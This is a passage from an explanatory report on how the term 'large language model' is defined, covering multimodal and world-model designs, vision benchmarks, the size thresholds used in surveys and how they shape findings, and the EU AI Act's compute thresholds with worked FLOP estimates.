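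The second design is tool use, which agents also rely on. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra decides when a conversation in the company's developer interface needs a picture and requests one from a separate model. One such model is GPT Image 2.5 Flare, which takes text and images and returns only images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*. GPT-6 Astra can read pictures itself, so it needs the tool only to make them. A company can replace the image generator without retraining the language model, but anything missing from the request and the attached images is lost, as tone of voice was in the old voice mode.

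GPT-4o uses the third design. Among open models, LongCat-Next and LLaDA2.0-Uni, a relative of the LLaDA diffusion model, both accept and produce text, images and sound. Qwen3-Omni fits the design only partly because, according to *OmniVChat* (2026), one component writes text and another produces the audio tokens. Some models that developers call unified are two pretrained networks joined by an adapter, and *HYDRA-X* (2026) argues that reading and drawing improve each other very little in such models.

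Outsiders sometimes can't tell which design a product uses. Google says only that its Nano Banana image models are "built on Gemini".

### Reading compared with seeing

A picture can contain words or things, and current models are much better with words.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions, once as ordinary text and once as a picture of that text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the strongest model and one small open model.

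| Model | Test | Text | Picture of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, exam questions | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 30.7 |

GPT-5.2 lost almost no accuracy. Misreading was not the main cause of the small model's collapse in mathematics, because it scored 94.8 when it first transcribed the picture and then received its own transcript as a new question. When given pictures, most of the models skipped the working and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter. Sun and colleagues fixed this in two open models by fine-tuning them on the pictures paired with reasoning the models had written themselves.

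*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, about 4.6 per question. All 42 models tested did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points and the others 25.5. Adding blank images to the original text changed scores by at most a point. Pictures of the written words caused a much smaller drop than pictures of the things, so the main difficulty was recognising what the pictures showed.

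Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a picture of a card does not always suggest the word "card". Two people who checked a sample identified 92% and 89% of the intended concepts. Gemini also made the pictures, which may be one reason Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest loss. Hua and colleagues repeated two of their filtering steps with an OpenAI model and got the same ranking, but did not replace the pictures.

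Models trail people most on questions whose answers have to be inferred from a scene. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about photos and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. It scored 6.6% without the pictures, so it was not just guessing from the wording. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the models' failures to misperceiving something visible, 41% to wrong guesses about what the picture does not show, and 5% to faulty logic.

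The human score is higher than it would otherwise be because the test includes only questions on which all the reviewers agreed. Models are also improving quickly on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0%. But different models often make the same basic errors. In one example from *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra and three models from other companies all answered that a person facing the camera was looking at it, although the person's eyes were turned to the left. Easy visual questions were also the main source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

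### Is GPT-4o still a language model?

Rogers and Luccioni's definition allows image input as long as the model outputs text, so it includes GPT-4o, which also meets the other criteria. OpenAI does not disclose how much text it trained GPT-4o on, but it was almost certainly at least a billion tokens. Users can direct the same model to many tasks with a prompt.

Other writers prefer a name that mentions the other media. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal "GPT-4 omni" combines text, vision, and audio* calls GPT-4o a "large multimodal model", and many researchers write "multimodal large language model". OpenAI described image generation as a capability of "our language models" when it added the feature. "Multimodal" is more informative, but a multimodal model can still be a language model. GPT-4o does everything with text that earlier LLMs did, and an extra ability is a poor reason to remove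 it from the class. Restricting the class to text-only models would also have odd results. Meta trained Chameleon to produce both text and images but withheld the parameters for image output, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Under a text-only rule, deleting those parameters would have turned Chameleon into an LLM.

The formal definition of a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, is too broad on its own because it includes systems that produce only image tokens, one after another. The requirement to generate text excludes them.

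Newer image generators make even that requirement harder to apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how testers gave the image generator biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, told it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, and graded the answer. Stable Diffusion can also produce letters, but testing it this way would make little sense. The newer generator probably still falls outside the class because its output is pixels, though OpenAI does not say whether part of it is a language model that plans the words.

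### World models and JEPA

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. The term is used loosely. An and colleagues apply it to models that handle all media in one transformer, while Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) describes a system that generates video environments, with sound, that a user can control in real time. Genie 4 is generative AI, but it produces a simulated place rather than text.

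The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Meta has developed, is further from an LLM because it does not generate anything a person could look at or read. It predicts a vector that represents the next observation. A video frame of 1280 × 720 pixels has about 2.8 million colour values, and most of them, such as reflections on a cup, do not matter to a robot that has to pick the cup up. With an encoder *E*, a predictor *g*, a current observation *x*, an action *a* and the observation *y* that follows, the loss in its simplest form is:

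$$L = \lVert g(E(x), a) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert^2$$

If the prediction is (0.9, 0.3) and the vector for what happened is (1.0, 0.1), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. An encoder that gave every scene the same vector would make the loss zero without learning anything. A common remedy is to compute the target with *Ē*, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the loss does not adjust directly.

A robot can use such a model to plan. Suppose the vector for its goal is (1.0, 0.2), and the model predicts (0.9, 0.7) for pushing the cup and (0.8, 0.3) for lifting it. The squared distances from the goal are 0.26 and 0.05, so the robot lifts the cup.

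ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) quotes several advocates of world models, who argue that text leaves out most of what a robot needs. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, writes that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn those of space and time, including how objects respond to force. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a world-model company, wants an agent to be able "to predict the consequences of its own actions". The roboticist Martial Hebert says that a chatbot cannot pick up a coffee mug, and that the geometry and contact forces involved are much more complex than predicting the next word. The argument may be right, but Li and LeCun both run companies that depend on it.

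Hebert's comparison is the weakest part of the case, because predicting the next word can be as hard as the problem the text is about. The argument about missing data is stronger, but it applies mainly to models trained on text alone, and GPT-4o was also trained on images, audio and video. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, similarly replies that current models can interpret images, process video and use tools. But Triggs adds that describing what should happen next is different from reliably predicting the result of one's own action. The low scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* support the advocates on this point, since training on images has not yet given models an ordinary person's grasp of a scene.

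JEPA's record is still modest. Triggs reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in laboratory tests, after Meta had adapted the model with video of robots. The result shows that learning from video can help a robot with new objects, but the tests did not compare JEPA with a multimodal language model.

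## Which systems and capabilities applied surveys and EU law count

Researchers who apply LLMs to a field such as cybersecurity or software testing usually define the term in a few sentences of background. They disagree about how big an LLM has to be and whether BERT is one. These disagreements affect the evidence, because a survey includes only the studies that fit its definition. EU law regulates a related class, general-purpose AI models, which regulators identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

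### From tens of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters

*Navigating LLM Ethics* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 192 papers, gives the lowest figure, putting the usual size of an LLM at "tens of millions to billions" of parameters. On size alone, that would include the 2017 translation transformer, whose base version had 65 million. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that there is no strict threshold but that models with more than a billion parameters generally count as LLMs.

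In *A Survey of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write that the term typically refers to transformers with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a minimum, since a model's ability also depends on its training data and computation. Their survey uses a cut-off of 10 billion. One of their examples, Meta's LLaMA, is smaller than the typical size, with 65 billion parameters in its largest version. Of the 28 openly available models in their main table, only 8 have 100 billion or more.

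Other surveys also say that LLMs have "hundreds of billions" of parameters but include much smaller models. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in its background section, but only 4 of the 12 models in its list of popular LLMs are that large. One of the other eight is BERT, with 340 million parameters. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase too, and gives as examples LLaMA and Codex, an OpenAI programming model with 12 billion parameters. It then includes models of any size that can generate text, down to the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million.

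Applied to five well-known models, these rules give different classes. T5 is a Google model from 2019 with both an encoder and a decoder.

| Rule | BERT, 340 million | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | T5, 11 billion | LLaMA, 65 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tens of millions or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| more than 1 billion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| more than 10 billion | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
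| 100 billion or more | no | no | no | no | yes |
| any size, if it can generate text | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some definitions of LLMs don't specify a minimum size. *HuDEx* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements in LLM output, requires a size above "a certain threshold". *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) treats LLMs as foundation models that learn from massive amounts of text to understand and generate language, with no minimum size.

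BERT is the hardest model to classify. Fayyazi and Yang (2023), in *On the Uses of Large Language Models to Interpret Ambiguous Cyberattack Descriptions*, call it "a pioneer LLM" but note that "large" became a relative term once much bigger models arrived. They refer to BERT and its relatives as "small-scale-LLMs". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, define LLMs as transformers with billions of parameters and describe BERT as "non-generative", yet name it as their example of an encoder-only LLM. In a footnote, they use "LLM" mainly for models trained on large volumes of natural language and "BERT" for models trained on domain-specific data.

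*LLMs4All*, which covers law, history and economics as well as the sciences, is also ambiguous about whether BERT counts as an LLM. It defines LLMs by their ability to estimate the next token, which fits GPT-3, but it lists predicting masked words, which is how BERT learned, among the ways to pretrain them.

Counting how often the phrase "large language model" occurs does not show which meaning is most common, because a paper that uses it for BERT counts the same as one that uses it for GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for the phrase and found that the number of matching papers rose from 0.40 a day to 8.58 after the release of ChatGPT.

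### How a definition changes a survey's findings

Wang and colleagues' survey shows how a definition affects which studies are included. They searched for papers on software testing from 2019 to October 2023 and removed those that used only encoder models, such as BERT, arguing that encoders cannot handle generative tasks, appeared relatively early, and had been used in almost no new models since 2021. The last reason is out of date, since ModernBERT appeared in 2024 and UltraBERT in 2026. Wang and colleagues kept small generative models partly to include more studies.

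The survey included 102 studies. About a third pretrained or fine-tuned a model, and the rest used prompts. That share depends heavily on the selection rule, because people usually fine-tune small models and prompt large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule against encoders removed 30 studies that all fine-tuned BERT, and that 20 of the survey's fine-tuning studies used generative models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

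| Which models count | Studies | Studies with pretraining or fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| generative models of any size (the survey's rule) | 102 | 34 | 33% |
| the same, plus encoders | 132 | 64 | 48% |
| generative models above 10 billion parameters | 82 | 14 | 17% |

The share of researchers in this field who train their models further could be reported as nearly half or as only one in six, depending on what is counted, even though the researchers did the same things in both cases.

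The definition can also change what a single experiment appears to show. *From Small to Large Language Models* reports a test on the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the US Constitution. For 65 of the essays, historians know whether Hamilton or Madison wrote it. The researchers used various models to turn each of these essays into a vector, then trained a simple classifier on 64 of them to name the author of the remaining one, repeating this for every essay. The table gives the average loss for one of the two classifiers they used. Lower is better.

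| How the essay became a vector | Loss |
|---|---|
| word counts | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa | 0.120 |
| BERT | 0.128 |
| GPT-4 | 0.174 |
| Llama 3 | 0.174 |
| Llama 2 | 0.178 |

If RoBERTa counts as an LLM, the best LLM did almost as well as plain word counts, but if only decoders count, the LLMs seem to have learned nothing useful. GPT-4 and the Llama models had about the same mean squared error as a program that ignored the text would have. Madison wrote 14 of the 65 essays, so a program that always gave him a probability of 14/65 would have an error of 14/65 × 51/65, or about 0.17.

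The test is limited because people don't normally use GPT-4 by averaging the vectors of an essay's tokens. The decoders also did better with the second classifier, with Llama 2 at 0.140 and BERT at 0.135. Compressing the word counts into a few dimensions gave a loss of 0.022 with the first classifier, far better than any of the neural models. LLMs therefore struggle with this task under either definition, but how badly they struggle depends on the definition.

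Fayyazi and Yang's study poses a similar problem for pooling results. They fine-tuned BERT and SecureBERT, a relative of RoBERTa trained on security text, on 618 descriptions of cyberattacks. Each model labeled the attacker's goals from a list of 14 tactics, such as gaining extra privileges. They compared these models with GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, which received only prompts. The fine-tuned models separated the tactics more precisely, while the prompted ones interpreted the descriptions more broadly. They describe this as a comparison of two ways to use LLMs, but in a review that excludes encoders such as BERT, the same result would show an older technique being more precise than LLMs.

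Reviewers can name the model behind each result, as Yao and colleagues do in their table of work on code security, so that readers can sort the studies by their own definition of a large language model.

### Capabilities as the mark of an LLM

Some surveys define LLMs by what they can do. Yao and colleagues give four features of a capable LLM: deep understanding of language, human-like text generation, awareness of context in knowledge-intensive fields, and a strong ability to follow instructions. Li and colleagues use a longer list from Zhao and colleagues that includes generating text, using knowledge, reasoning, conforming to human values, interacting with an environment and using tools.

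Of these features, understanding separates the nine systems least clearly, because researchers usually measure it with tests such as paraphrase recognition and question answering, on which BERT set records in 2018. The entries in the table are judgments based on test results and design, and "knowledge" means facts or patterns learned in training.

| System | Generates text | Uses knowledge | In-context learning | Follows instructions | Reasons step by step |
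|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2007 phrase table | possible, but not its use | word sequences only | no | no | no |
| 2017 transformer | translations only | for translation only | no | no | no |
| BERT | poorly | after fine-tuning | hardly | no | no |
| GPT-3 | yes | yes | yes | unreliably | to a limited extent |
| InstructGPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | to a limited extent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | yes | examples lower its scores | yes | yes |
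| Stable Diffusion | no | about how things look | no | only to make pictures | no |
| LLaDA | yes | yes | yes | yes | in school mathematics |
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In-context learning comes closest to separating GPT-3 from the older systems. Zhao and colleagues group it with instruction following and step-by-step reasoning as "emergent" abilities that smaller models lack. *HuDEx* names the same three abilities, and Jukić describes in-context learning as a key strength of LLMs.

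The model sizes at which these abilities are supposed to appear are much less certain. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which instruction training helped a version of Google's LaMDA on new tasks at 68 billion parameters, but not at 8 billion or fewer. In another study, Google's PaLM needed at least 62 billion parameters to do well on four sets of tests. Step-by-step prompting helped PaLM and LaMDA with arithmetic only above 60 billion parameters.

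These numbers depend on which models the researchers had. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the second result shows only that PaLM needed more than 8 billion parameters and at most 62 billion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this.

Better training has since greatly lowered the limits. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, and Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when given them as text. A definition that requires both large size and these abilities would exclude smaller models that have the abilities. It could also exclude some very large models, since Zhao and colleagues note that emergent abilities may not occur in every LLM.

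Tool use and interaction with an environment are even weaker markers, because they depend on the software around a model as well as on its training. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools when it was released, but few people would say it wasn't a large language model.

### The EU's general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A company cannot easily tell from this definition whether its model qualifies.

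Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

The European Commission decided that listing the capabilities a model must have was not feasible, because models and their uses vary too much. It chose computation because that is fairly easy to estimate and combines the number of parameters with the number of training examples. It singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It concluded that no other kind of output gives a model so many uses. It included images and video because a model that makes them from text can still serve many purposes, though usually fewer.

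The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers spend on a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The European Commission justified it with estimates for eight models that it did not name. Two of them show how far the test is from a limit on size. The calculation is the usual one, six times the parameters times the training tokens:

$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22}$$

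$$6 \times (0.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23}$$

The model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, but the smaller one, with 600 million, passes it because its developers trained it on eleven times as much text.

### Exceptions in both directions

The threshold is only an indication. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not a general-purpose model, and one that falls short can still qualify if it is unusually general. Among the examples in the guidelines are these:

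| Model | Training FLOP | Passes the numerical test? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on a broad range of text from the web | 10²⁴ | yes | probably |
| trained on text, but cannot do many tasks | 10²² | no | no |
| only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | yes | no |
| only makes music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | yes | no |
| only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | no | no |

By the same reasoning, a successor to the 2017 transformer that could only translate would probably not count, however much computation its training took.

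The category is wider than "large language model" because it includes models that don't generate text. A company that trains an image or video generator with enough computation has much the same duties as one that trains a chatbot. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

The category is narrower in another respect. Pretraining the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold. Most definitions of an LLM would include this model because it writes text and follows instructions, but under the guidelines it would qualify only through the exception for unusually general models.

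The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which adds duties such as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. OpenAI's last round of training for InstructGPT used 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3, so an outside firm that did the same to another company's model would not become its provider.

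The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the AI Act means. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies released all nine systems before the 2025 date.

### Estimating the computation behind nine systems

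Two of the nine systems are close enough to 10²³ FLOP that the estimate needs some care. One is LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

This is about 10% over the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²³. LLaDA probably counts as general even if it falls slightly short, because it handles mathematics, translation and conversation.

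The other is Stable Diffusion. Counting parameters and tokens does not suit an image generator, so the European Commission offers a second method: multiply the number of processors, the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its unnamed examples is an image diffusion model with a billion parameters that took 200,000 processor-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations per second and half of full speed, that gives:

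$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

Stable Diffusion has the same basic design and a similar size, so about 10²³ is a reasonable guess for it too. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| System | Parameters | Training FLOP | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2007 phrase table | up to 300 billion counts | about 10¹³ additions | five phrase lengths × 2 trillion tokens |
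| 2017 transformer, big version | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | its developers |
| BERT, large version | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | GPT-3's developers |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | its developers |
| InstructGPT, largest version | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | GPT-3 plus less than 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, pretraining only |
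| Stable Diffusion | about 1 billion | about 10²³ | a similar model |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6 × 8 billion × 2.3 trillion |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | undisclosed | – |

Training GPT-4o almost certainly took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, since OpenAI had already used three times that many for GPT-3 four years earlier. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether GPT-4o passes 10²⁵. DeepSeek-R1 reaches about a third of that higher threshold.

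### Nine systems under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to the nine systems. Rogers and Luccioni count only models that generate text, are pretrained on at least a billion tokens of text and are reused for other tasks. Zhao and colleagues require a transformer language model with more than 10 billion parameters. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues follow the strictest common usage and count only decoders trained to follow instructions. The last column applies the EU's numerical test without its exceptions.

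| System | Rogers and Luccioni | Zhao and colleagues | Instruction-tuned decoder | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2007 phrase table | yes | no | no | no |
| 2017 transformer | no | no | no | no |
| BERT | yes | no | no | no |
| GPT-3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| InstructGPT, largest version | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stable Diffusion | no | no | no | borderline |
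| LLaDA | yes | no | doubtful | borderline, probably yes |
| GPT-4o | yes | size undisclosed, probably yes | yes | almost certainly yes |

The phrase table has more counts than GPT-3 has parameters, and it does not meet the second definition only because it is not a transformer. Its "yes" in the first column is lenient, because its reuse for other tasks is debatable.

It is doubtful whether LLaDA counts as an instruction-tuned decoder. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, but each of its tokens can attend to later ones, which a decoder's mask prevents. It is also too small to meet the 10-billion-parameter cut-off.

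That cut-off was reasonable in 2023 but no longer works well. The survey's table includes the 11-billion-parameter T5 from 2019, but the cut-off would exclude the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on fifteen times as much text as T5 and took more computation to train than GPT-3.
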